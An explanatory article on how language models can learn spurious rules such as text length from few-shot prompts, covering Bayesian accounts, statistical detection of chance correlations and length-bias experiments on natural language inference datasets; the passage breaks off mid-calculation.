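# Spurious Correlations in Few-Shot In-Context Learning

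## How a language model can learn the wrong rule from a few examples

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A user who wants to sort film reviews can paste in a few reviews with their labels, add one without a label, and let the model continue the text. Each labelled example is a demonstration, and a prompt with a handful of them is a few-shot prompt. The method became popular with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, because it needs very little data and no training run. But a few demonstrations usually fit more than one rule, and the model may follow one the user didn't intend.

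Take a prompt with these four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| The acting was superb, the story held my attention from the first scene to the last, and I left the cinema happy. | 1 |
| Dull and far too loud. | 0 |
| A warm, funny film with a clever script, and the two leads play off each other beautifully all the way through. | 1 |
| I wanted my money back. | 0 |

The user means 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. But both positive reviews are long and both negative ones are short, a coincidence that four examples can easily produce. "Label 1 if the review is positive" gets all four labels right, and so does "label 1 if the review is long". A grid of the two properties makes it plain where the rules part:

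| | Long review | Short review |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Both rules give 1 (two demonstrations) | Sentiment rule gives 1, length rule gives 0 (no demonstration) |
| **Negative** | Sentiment rule gives 0, length rule gives 1 (no demonstration) | Both rules give 0 (two demonstrations) |

Every demonstration is either long and positive or short and negative, so both the sentiment rule and the length rule fit. To find out which rule the model follows, the user needs a conflict example, which is a text that gets different labels under the two rules. "Loved every minute." is one, because its label is 1 under the sentiment rule and 0 under the length rule. A long, rambling complaint would also work.

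The model never states a rule. At each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the user reads the label off those probabilities. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, use labels 1 and 0 in the same way and write the prediction as

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \; p\big(v(y) \mid \text{demonstrations},\, x\big),$$

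where $x$ is the new text and $v(y)$ is the label as it appears on the page. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.50 after the last review and "0" a probability of 0.35, with the rest spread over other tokens, the prediction is 1. Other things besides the rule push these numbers around. Models tend to favour the label that is most common in the prompt and the label that came last, so Si and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations and corrected the probabilities for such leanings. Even the digits are not quite neutral. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that "0" already leans towards "negative" from training, which would give the sentiment rule a small head start in the prompt above.

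### Features, shortcuts and where the correlation comes from

A feature is any property of a text that could help predict its label, such as sentiment, topic, length or a closing exclamation mark. The intended feature is the one the user wants the label to depend on. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the examples but does not define the task, and a shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious feature. Two features are confounded when they vary together in the examples, so that their effects on the label cannot be separated. A prompt is underspecified when its examples fit two or more rules equally well. Si and colleagues write each feature as a function $h$ that returns 0 or 1 for a text. The demonstrations are underspecified if $y = h_1(x) = h_2(x)$ for all of them, and a conflict example is any text with $h_1(x) \neq h_2(x)$.

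Nothing in the prompt marks length as the spurious feature. An editor who wanted to flag long reviews could have written the same four lines, and then sentiment would be the spurious feature. So when a model picks the "wrong" rule from an underspecified prompt, that rule still fits the examples. The model's preference for one of two equally predictive features, which Si and colleagues call a feature bias, has failed to match what the user meant.

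A shortcut can come from a correlation in the prompt, as in the four reviews, or in the model's training text. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind "acquired" and the second "instinctive". As an example of the second kind, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that models learn during training to associate sentence patterns with topics, so the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?", still gets the answer "France". A user can fix a correlation in the prompt by choosing other demonstrations, but one from training is already in the model before the first demonstration. Song and colleagues also point out that a bias from training can make it easier for the model to pick up one pattern in the demonstrations rather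 than another.

### The Bayesian account

Why would a model settle on one rule when the demonstrations favour neither? The best-developed answer treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities by evidence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the structure of training text. In their theory every document has a hidden concept that governs which words follow which. A short biography, for instance, runs from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. Its prediction is then an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

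$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

For the four reviews, let there be just two concepts, the sentiment rule $S$ and the length rule $L$. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them after demonstrations $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$:

$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{prompt})}{P(L \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(S)}{P(L)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, S)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, L)}.$$

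The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. (The formula assumes that the review texts themselves are equally probable under both rules and that only the labels carry evidence.)

Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong whichever rule is true. Label 1 on a long positive review then has probability 0.9 under both the sentiment rule and the length rule, so any number of these demonstrations leaves the odds between the rules at their prior value. Label 1 on a short positive review has probability 0.9 under the sentiment rule but 0.1 under the length rule, so each such demonstration multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of sentiment.

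Let the prior odds be 100 to 1 for the length rule, and add conflict examples with labels that follow sentiment:

| Conflict examples in the prompt | Odds, length to sentiment | Probability of the sentiment rule | Probability of the sentiment label on a new conflict text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 11.1 to 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 1 to 7.3 | 88% | 80% |

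The user needs three conflict examples to overturn the wrong rule, but that number depends on how many labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, each conflict example would multiply the odds of the right rule by only 2.3 (0.7 divided by 0.3), and the user would need six.

The prior of 100 to 1 is made up and probably backwards for this pair of features, since people write far more about whether a film is good than about how long a review is. The prior would then work against an editor who wants to flag long reviews. It is less clear what sets the prior in a real model. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) proposes that a language model gives lower prior odds to more complex hypotheses, and fits its accuracy results with a formula that includes a penalty for complexity. Such a penalty would favor a crude rule like "long means 1" if length is simple for a system that processes tokens and has no direct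 count of words.

The main theorem of Xie and colleagues gives no guarantee for the four-review prompt. They prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows, the prediction becomes the best possible one if the true concept is distinguishable, meaning that each demonstration, on average, separates it from every other concept by more than the noise that comes from stringing unrelated examples together. Two rules that agree on every demonstration don't meet this condition. For such cases, the paper proves a weaker result, that the expected error still falls as the examples get longer, because concepts that are hard to tell apart give similar outputs. But that error is an average over test texts from the same source as the demonstrations. If short positive reviews hardly ever occur there, a model can follow the length rule and still have a low average error, but the guarantee doesn't extend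 to a user whose next batch of reviews is full of them.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial text with five hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but it stayed flat when the training text had only one concept. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training. If real models worked this way, a model could learn a shortcut from the examples only if it already had a matching concept.

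Real models fit the theory only loosely. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work which found that language models violate the martingale property, a consistency condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the examples carries no information. The constant factor of 9 is also too high. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the evidence as growing more slowly than the number of examples. If it grew with the square root of the number of conflict examples, for instance, overturning odds of 100 to 1 would take five of them instead of three. Even so, examples that fit both rules equally well cannot favour either, which is the part of the account that matters most for shortcuts.

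### Recognising a task or learning a mapping

The calculations above assume that the model uses the pairing of each text with its label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found surprisingly little evidence that models do this. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and read predictions from each in two ways (which they count as 12 models). Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, and the tests covered up to 26 datasets. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and by 2.6 on average in classification. Replacing the demonstration texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the usual way of reading predictions.

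Their explanation is that demonstrations mostly help the model recognise a task it already knows. Film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" are enough for it to recognise sentiment classification, and it then applies what it learned in training, regardless of which label each review has. This is partly compatible with Xie and colleagues' full theory, in which the texts and the format are also evidence about the concept. The two explanations differ on how much the pairing of texts with labels matters.

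If the model only recognises tasks, a coincidence between length and label in the prompt should do almost no harm, since the model would sort the reviews by sentiment anyway. Conflict examples would barely help, and a user who wanted an unusual rule could not teach it by adding demonstrations. If the pairings of reviews and labels do affect the model's answers, it can follow an accidental pattern whenever its prior favours that pattern, and a few conflict examples can prevent this.

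Later experiments mostly support the second view, at least for larger models. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test on models from the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families. When in-context learning beat guessing, random labels almost always made the predictions worse. They give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect: accuracy is less sensitive than the probability the model gives to the right label, the effect grows beyond 16 demonstrations, only one of the earlier models had more than 20 billion parameters, and performance on some tasks may have been near chance already. Kossen and colleagues also had LLaMa-2 models tell apart private messages written by two of the paper's authors. The models could not have seen this mapping in training, yet they performed well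 above chance.

Pan and colleagues tested task recognition separately from learning the mapping between inputs and labels. When the labels were random, so that the model could rely only on recognition, accuracy stayed about flat as models and prompts grew. Accuracy rose as both grew when the labels were arbitrary symbols, which force the model to learn the mapping. Most of the supporting evidence from Min and colleagues came from models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, which rely mostly on recognition.

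Reversed labels are a harder test of whether a prompt can override what a model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the prompt but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt would score near zero. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and to as low as 31% for Google's PaLM. It fell no further than chance for the original GPT-3 models or for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with extra training on instructions. Kossen and colleagues are more doubtful that prompts can fully override a model's tendencies from training, because performance in their tests levelled off when the labels went against those tendencies. Small models seem to have changed little, since *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion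 parameters and found none that learned the reversed meanings.

Reversing "positive" and "negative" demands more of a model than choosing between sentiment and length, because both rules fit every label in the four-review prompt. These experiments therefore measure how strong a prior can be, but provide little evidence about which of two features a model would pick. They suggest that the risk changes with model size. A small model will mostly apply the task it recognises, whether or not it is the right one, while a larger model makes more use of the pairings in the prompt, including accidental ones. Drawing on results from Pan and colleagues, Song and colleagues suggest that this is why larger models can be more susceptible to shortcuts in the prompt.

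## Why correlations in a short prompt are hard to detect

Short prompts often contain accidental correlations, which matters if larger models use them. A prompt has few examples and each text has many features, so some feature will usually correlate with the labels by chance. Reading the prompt carefully doesn't help much in detecting these correlations, and neither does the usual test of accuracy on new texts.

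### Features that separate the labels by luck

Go back to the four film reviews, and suppose that length has nothing to do with sentiment. Rank the reviews from shortest to longest. The two positive reviews can occupy two of the four ranks in six ways, and if length is irrelevant, all six are equally likely. In one of the six the positive reviews are the two longest, and in another they are the two shortest. Either way, some cut-off in length gets every label right, so the chance of a perfect separation is 2 in 6, or 1 in 3. For $m$ positive and $m$ negative examples, the same reasoning gives

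$$P = \frac{2}{\binom{2m}{m}},$$

where the binomial coefficient $\binom{2m}{m}$ counts the ways to choose $m$ ranks out of $2m$. With $k$ irrelevant features that are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of them separates the labels is $1 - (1 - P)^k$.

| Examples | Ways to place the positive ones | Chance for one irrelevant feature | Chance for at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
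| 2 + 2 | 6 | 1 in 3 | over 99.9% |
| 4 + 4 | 70 | 1 in 35 | 76.5% |
| 8 + 8 | 12,870 | 1 in 6,435 | 0.8% |

With eight examples, length alone is unlikely to fit perfectly by chance, but three times in four at least one of the 50 features will. Fifty is not an overestimate. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* uses 37 features of a passage, including hedging, acronyms, parenthetical asides and direct address to the reader, and every word in the texts is another candidate.

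The figures assume features that vary by degree and have no ties, such as length in characters. These match the labels more often than yes-or-no features do, because any cut-off that separates the labels counts. A yes-or-no feature that each text has with probability one half has a 1 in 8 chance of matching the labels (or their reverse) for four examples, and a 1 in 128 chance for eight. Fifty such features would still give at least one perfect match in 32% of eight-example prompts.

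A significance test can't flag the problem in the four-review prompt. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong, and by convention the pattern counts as significant when that probability is below 5%. Here it is 33%, even though the separation is perfect. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* states that the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, can never give a probability below 5% with seven or fewer observations in total, however much the groups differ. But a result above 5% means only that chance could explain the pattern, and a model can follow a chance pattern as easily as a real one.

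### Partial correlations

With 16 examples, a shortcut is very unlikely to separate the labels perfectly by chance, but an imperfect one can still do harm. Under the 100-to-1 prior from the Bayesian example, a length rule that misses two of the 16 labels is still slightly more probable than a sentiment rule that misses none.

The correlation coefficient measures the strength of the linear relation between two quantities, from 0 (none) to 1 or −1 (perfect). With 16 examples, the correlation between a feature and the label has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to pass a significance test at the 5% level. The test is designed so that an irrelevant feature passes 5% of the time. Among 50 independent irrelevant features, an average of 2.5 pass, and the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. This is called the multiple comparisons problem.

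The same test also misses most real correlations of moderate size. Suppose that in the source of the reviews the true correlation between length and sentiment is 0.3. (For a yes-or-no feature and a label that both split evenly, this means that they agree in 65% of texts.) The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. To calculate it, statisticians use Fisher's transformation of the correlation, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has an approximately normal distribution with variance $1/(N-3)$ for $N$ examples, as *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* sets out. For 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the transformed correlation has to be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard deviations from zero, which gives

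$$N \approx 3 + \left(\frac{2.80}{0.31}\right)^2 \approx 85.$$

*Multimodal Physiological Responses During Sentence Recognition at Individualized Speech-in-Noise Thresholds*, a hearing study, uses the same approximation to plan its replication and also gets 85 cases for a true correlation of 0.3, 47 for 0.4, and 30 for 0.5. With 16 examples, the power to detect a correlation of 0.3 is only about 20%.

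A user who tests 50 features on a 16-example prompt will very probably get a false alarm and will probably miss a real correlation of 0.3. The standard remedy for false alarms, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the threshold falls to 0.1%, which raises the required correlation from 0.5 to 0.74. False alarms become rare, but the power to detect a true correlation of 0.3 drops to 1 or 2%, and the user would need about 180 examples to reach 80% power.

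These numbers rest on several assumptions:

- The demonstrations are a random sample. In practice people pick clear or typical cases, and the picking can create a correlation of its own.
- The feature has a roughly normal distribution. For a yes-or-no feature that half the texts have, an exact test with eight positive and eight negative examples needs 14 matches out of 16, which happens by luck 1% of the time. At least one of 50 such features then passes in 40% of prompts rather than 92%.
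- The label is normal as well, which a label of 0 or 1 can't be, so 85 is only an approximation.
- The 50 features are independent of each other.

The independence assumption is the least realistic, since long reviews also have more commas, adjectives and names. If the 50 features form ten groups of five near-copies, there are only about ten independent chances for a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm falls from 92% to 40%, and the probability of a perfect separation with eight examples falls from 76.5% to 25%. The average number of false alarms stays at 2.5, because it is the sum of each feature's probability of a false alarm, whether or not the features are related. But the false alarms now come in clusters. When length happens to correlate with the label, commas and adjectives tend to as well, so the user has even less chance of working out which of them a model might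 follow.

Spurious correlations are harder to detect when the source also contains them, because more examples from that source don't reliably separate the spurious feature from the intended one. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a test around this kind of ambiguity. Each sentence has two features that could determine its label, so "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. One example of each label can't show which feature does. They note that more examples settle the question if the features are sufficiently decorrelated. If the two features are independent, each example after the first has a one-half probability of ruling out the wrong one, and the chance that 20 examples fail to rule it out is about 1 in 500,000. If the features agree in 90% of texts, that chance is 12%.

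### Why accuracy on new texts doesn't reveal a shortcut

Users usually check a classifier with a held-out test, in which they set some labelled texts aside, have the model predict their labels and count how many it gets right. This works well for detecting correlations that appear in the prompt purely by chance. If length correlates with sentiment in the prompt but not in the source of the examples, a model that relies on length will get about half of the held-out labels right, and the user will notice.

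Suppose the reviews in a prompt and the held-out reviews come from the same website, where 90% of the positive reviews are long and 90% of the negative ones are short. A model that predicts sentiment from length alone will get 90% of the held-out reviews right, while a model that judges sentiment but makes some mistakes might get 88%. A user who compares the two on held-out accuracy will choose the one that uses length. On a site where length is unrelated to sentiment, that model's accuracy drops to 50%, and on a site where short reviews tend to be positive, it can do worse than guessing.

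*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that, for datasets in general, if the way people collect data ties a feature to a label, a larger sample collected the same way will have the same bias, and a model that exploits it will do well on a test set from that sample. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers who wrote contradictions for training data tended to use words like "not" and "nobody". The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is correlated with contradiction in the crowdsourced data but not in text from more natural conditions. Treating "not" as a sign of contradiction therefore improves a model's score on a held-out portion of the crowdsourced data.

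Results on a held-out set can show that a model relies on length, but average accuracy obscures this. In a test of 100 reviews from the website, about ten are conflict examples, and the length rule gets all of them wrong. A user would notice this by scoring those examples separately or by using a test set that balances length against sentiment, but would have to think of length first. The survey describes two other checks with the same requirement. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the label, such as length, and checks whether the prediction changes. A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that should flip the label and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

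A strong correlation in the source also makes corrective examples rare in the prompt. A random draw of 16 reviews from this website has a 19% chance of containing no conflict examples and only a 21% chance of containing three or more, the number needed to overturn prior odds of 100 to 1.

### Why readers overlook the second rule

Anyone who measured length in 16 examples would notice a correlation as strong as the one on the website. People rarely measure it, because they read a prompt with the task in mind. They check whether each review's label is right, and it always is. To notice that length also predicts the label, they would have to compare the reviews on properties unrelated to the task, and there is no limit to how many such properties they could check.

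Checking the labels one at a time can't reveal a second rule that also fits them. In *Hindsight Neglect*, a public contest task described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the prompt contains ten bets and asks whether taking each one was the right decision. The intended rule depends on the expected value, which is the average gain or loss given the odds. In all ten demonstrations, the bets with a positive expected value also happened to win and the others happened to lose, so "right if the person won" fits just as well. Crowd workers agreed with the labels in 100% of the cases they checked, which confirms that the answers are correct but doesn't show whether the workers could have found the second rule if asked to look for one. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) makes the same distinction between a demonstration that is correct for the task and one that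 is useful in the prompt. Its usefulness depends on the other demonstrations and on the texts the user will ask about, and neither is visible from the demonstration alone.

People who look for the rule aren't especially good at finding it. Tamkin and colleagues gave human participants and language models the same sequences of up to 20 ambiguous sentences, with the correct answer after each guess, and compared both with an ideal reasoner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples allow only one rule. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model from 2022, did significantly better than the people, who were about level with much weaker models, and every model fell well short of the ideal. People also have feature biases. When Tamkin and colleagues showed them two examples and an instruction that didn't name the category, they scored near 50% on most tasks, as expected when the examples can't settle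 the question. But they scored 100% on the task in which negation decided the label, apparently because they assumed without evidence that negation was the point. A reader with that kind of bias may notice a stray "not" sooner than a difference in length.

These participants were not told what the task was. Someone who wrote the prompt already knows the task, so they have even less reason to look for another rule.

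A language model can do the search. *UNMASK* (2026) includes a prompt for finding patterns that recur across a set of examples, are irrelevant to the task and are specific enough for anyone to verify as present or absent in a new text. The model must name exact words, counts or thresholds for each pattern, a step that human readers skip. The search is still subject to the multiple comparisons problem, because if the model proposes enough patterns for 16 texts, some will fit by chance. The result is a list of candidates, and someone still has to decide which ones to worry about.

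### Is every predictive word suspect?

Gardner and colleagues give a radical answer to that question. In a language understanding task, they argue, no single feature should carry any information about the label by itself, so every simple correlation between a feature and a label is spurious. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. For two labels it means

$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } x_i,$$

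where $x_i = 1$ means that the text has the feature, for instance that it contains a certain word. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word does occur more often in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and wouldn't settle on a label from that word alone. On this view the correlation is a fact about how often reviewers use a word, and it tells us little about whether a machine understands them.

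They also give a simple model of how such correlations get into data. A collector draws from an unbiased supply of texts in which "amazing" is equally common under both labels. Whenever he draws a negative text containing the word, he discards it with probability $r$ and draws another. He keeps all the positive texts with the word but only a share $1 - r$ of the negative ones, so a text containing it is positive with probability $1/(2 - r)$, or 52.6% if $r$ is 0.1. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't bring the figure back to 50%, but it does make the deviation easier to detect.

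To detect it, Gardner and colleagues use

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0)/n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the word's occurrences that have a given label, $p_0$ is the share expected without bias (one half for two labels), and $n$ is the number of occurrences of the word, which can be far smaller than the number of texts. They applied this to SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, with a significance level of 1% and a Bonferroni correction for all 28,000 words in it. Each word then needs a $z$ of about 5. In a two-label dataset of that kind, a word that occurs 100 times would have to go with one label in 75% of cases, but a word that occurs 10,000 times would need only 52.5%, just under what the careless collector produces.

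The test found a very large number of words. Some were obvious, like "nobody" for contradiction, but the two strongest for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which a reader would not pick out. Models seem to learn these weak correlations too. After further training on SNLI, the small language model ALBERT favoured "entailment" by 14.7 percentage points more when given only one of the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label than when given only one of the 50 with the lowest. Single words are unusual inputs, as the paper acknowledges, so this may not reflect how the model treats the same words inside a sentence.

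Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with a positive label. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein's criterion is based on this effect of replacing a word. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the correct label. A correlation is a concern when the feature predicts the label in the data even though the label is invariant to it.

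He shows with a small grammar for restaurant reviews that a feature can meet either criterion without meeting the other. If 90% of pizza reviews are positive and 90% of sushi reviews are negative, the dish predicts the label without affecting it. Balancing the labels for each dish removes that correlation, but "delicious" will still be more common in positive reviews because of what it means. To make "delicious" uninformative as well, reviewers would have to write "isn't delicious" as often as "is delicious". The label would still depend on the word, since swapping it for "disappointing" would reverse the verdict. A realistic grammar would require so many of these balances that hardly any dataset could meet them all. Correlation with the label is therefore necessary for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, but not sufficient, and telling which correlated features are spurious takes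 knowledge of the task.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that the "amazing" correlation is useful to someone who just wants accurate labels, but they want it removed when the aim is to test understanding. Someone who pastes reviews into a prompt mostly wants accurate labels on the next batch, so Eisenstein's criterion suits that user better. However, *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that the label really does depend on some spurious features, and that neither criterion handles these. For example, deleting "not" often reverses the meaning of a review, but a model that always treats "not" as negative will get "not bad at all" wrong.

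The statistical test is useless for a prompt of 16 examples. Suppose that 16 reviews contain 400 different words. At the 1% level with a correction for 400 tests, a word needs a $z$ of about 4.1 to be significant. Even a word that appears once in each of the eight positive reviews and in no negative one has a $z$ of only 2.8. The normal approximation behind $z$ is poor for so few occurrences, but the exact probability, 1 in 256, is also far above the required 1 in 40,000. If the 16 reviews come from a dataset of thousands, the user can run the test on the whole dataset to find which words correlate with each label there, but this won't detect correlations that arose by chance when the 16 were drawn.

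Eisenstein's question is whether changing a feature should change the label, and the answer doesn't depend on the number of examples. Changing the word "amazing" should change the label, but changing a review's length should not. The user still has to think of the feature, and the answer doesn't show whether the model relies on it. But once the user has thought of length, the prompt is easy to repair, since replacing one long positive review with "Loved every minute." is enough to break the perfect match between length and label.

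## Text length as the unintended feature

The four film reviews are fictional, but length also correlates with the label in real datasets. The best-known cases come from natural language inference. To build SNLI, crowd workers read a sentence (the premise) and wrote three more (the hypotheses), one for each label: entailment (must be true given the premise), neutral (might be true) and contradiction. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that entailed hypotheses tend to be short and neutral ones long. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, whereas 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. If length were unrelated to the label, each label would account for about a third of the hypotheses at any length.

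The workers seem to have saved effort. They could write something that must be true by deleting words from the premise, and 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. For something that might be true, they could add a purpose, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." Part of the correlation may also follow from the definition of entailment, since every added detail is another claim that the premise might not support.

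But the correlation varies between datasets. It is weaker in MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) reports that neutral hypotheses are also longer in two Chinese datasets. For the clinical dataset MedNLI, *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports nearly equal average lengths of 5.6 words for entailment and contradiction and 5.2 for neutral. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, entailed hypotheses tend to be the longest and neutral ones the shortest. A rule that looks only at the order of lengths got 51% of the labels right before the dataset was filtered, and 39% on the normal version afterwards. A model that had learned from SNLI that long hypotheses are neutral would do worse than guessing on the unfiltered version.

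### Sixteen demonstrations from opposite ends of the range

Gururangan and colleagues studied models trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether a model can pick up length from a few demonstrations in the prompt. They used seven two-label datasets: four for inference (QNLI, RTE, WNLI and HANS), one for sentiment (SST-2), and two for paraphrase detection (MRPC and the English part of PAWS-X). The five models were GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), OPT (6.7 billion), Llama 2 and Mistral (7 billion each), and Llama 3 (8 billion), the newest, which came out in 2024.

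Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Schoch and Ji took the eight longest training texts with one label and the eight shortest with the other, so that length separated the labels perfectly. They then did the reverse, taking the shortest texts with the first label and the longest with the second. For comparison, they both ran prompts with randomly chosen demonstrations and fine-tuned each model (changed its weights by further training) on 200 texts chosen by length in the same way.

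The researchers tested whether a model relied on text length by sorting the test texts into six equal bins from shortest to longest and computing the accuracy for each label in each bin. Suppose the short demonstrations are all labeled "true" and the long ones "false", which makes short false texts and long true texts the conflict examples. A model that uses length will answer "true" too often on short texts and too rarely on long ones. From the shortest bin to the longest, its accuracy will therefore fall on true texts and rise on false ones.

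Some made-up numbers show why the breakdown is necessary. Take a model that gets 70% of the texts right at every length when the demonstrations are random, and suppose a biased prompt shifts its answers by 15 percentage points at both ends:

| | Shortest texts | Longest texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy on true texts** | 85% | 55% |
| **Accuracy on false texts** | 55% | 85% |
| **Average** | 70% | 70% |

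Overall accuracy hasn't changed, so a user who checks only that won't notice the problem. When length is unrelated to the label in the source, a held-out test exposes a model that relies on length alone, but a model that relies on it only partly can pass. The harm is easier to see in a model that was already accurate. At 95% accuracy, it can gain at most 5 points on texts that fit the length rule, but it can lose far more on texts that contradict it.

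Long texts might also be harder for any model, which would make accuracy fall with length even without a shortcut. The random prompts show how accuracy varies with length when the demonstrations have no built-in correlation. Swapping the labels is a second check, since it would reverse an effect of the prompt but not an effect of difficulty.

### What the biased prompts did

The models did worse on test texts whose length didn't match that of the demonstrations with the same label. Schoch and Ji focus on HANS and PAWS-X, which are difficult by design because the two sentences in each pair share most of their words. In a HANS-style pair, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", although every word of the first occurs in the second. The paper plots the accuracies in bar charts without reducing them to a single measure of bias, so its findings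 are more about the direction of the effect and how it changes with the set-up than about its size.

With Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, Schoch and Ji varied the number of demonstrations from 2 to 32. The bias generally began at around 8 and typically grew with more. It grew even though the demonstrations became less extreme, because a longer prompt has to reach further into the middle of the range. In one set of QNLI prompts, for instance, the long texts averaged 446 words in the two-example prompt and 276 in the one with 32 examples. (All these counts include the fixed wording of the prompt.)

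At first sight this growth contradicts the Bayesian account, in which examples that fit both rules leave the odds between them unchanged. One way to reconcile them is to notice that a label can follow from the intended rule without the model being able to tell. Suppose the length rule gives each label in the prompt a probability of 0.9, while the model, which is poor at the intended task, gives the right label only 0.6. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of length. If the prior odds are 100 to 1 for the intended task, they fall to about 4 to 1 after eight demonstrations, and after 16 they are about 7 to 1 for length. These inputs are invented and nobody has fitted them to the experiment. But the calculation does predict that a length bias will grow fastest on tasks the model finds hard, and that it will barely grow on tasks where the model's own judgement already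 fits the labels. If so, results from HANS and PAWS-X overstate the risk for something as easy as sorting film reviews. (Si and colleagues found that GPT-3 preferred sentiment to length when both fit the labels.)

Model size made no consistent difference. Schoch and Ji compared four versions of OPT, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and found length bias across the range, though its strength depended on the dataset. Song and colleagues suggest that larger models are more susceptible to shortcuts in the prompt, and this result doesn't refute them, since even the largest OPT model tested is small by current standards. The result is harder to reconcile with the view that small models merely recognise the task and ignore the pairing of texts with labels, because such a model would give the same answers whichever label the long demonstrations had. Schoch and Ji believe that their results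 extend to larger models, but they ran each experiment on a single graphics processor and could not test any model above 8 billion parameters.

### How small a difference is enough

Choosing the longest and shortest texts in a dataset is a worst case that few users would create by accident, so Schoch and Ji also drew the 16 demonstrations at random from wider pools. They describe the pools as the longest and shortest 0.25%, 0.5% and 0.75% of each class, but these percentages can't be right. Each prompt needs eight texts from a single class, and 0.75% of WNLI's entire training set of 635 texts is fewer than five.

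The numbers must be fractions, meaning a quarter, a half and three quarters of the class. The average lengths in the paper's appendix confirm this. The shortest quarter of a class and its longest three quarters together make up the whole class, and so do its shorter and longer halves. For the true texts in HANS, the two combinations give

$$0.25 \times 16.92 + 0.75 \times 21.77 = 20.56 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 18.72 + 0.5 \times 22.39 = 20.56,$$

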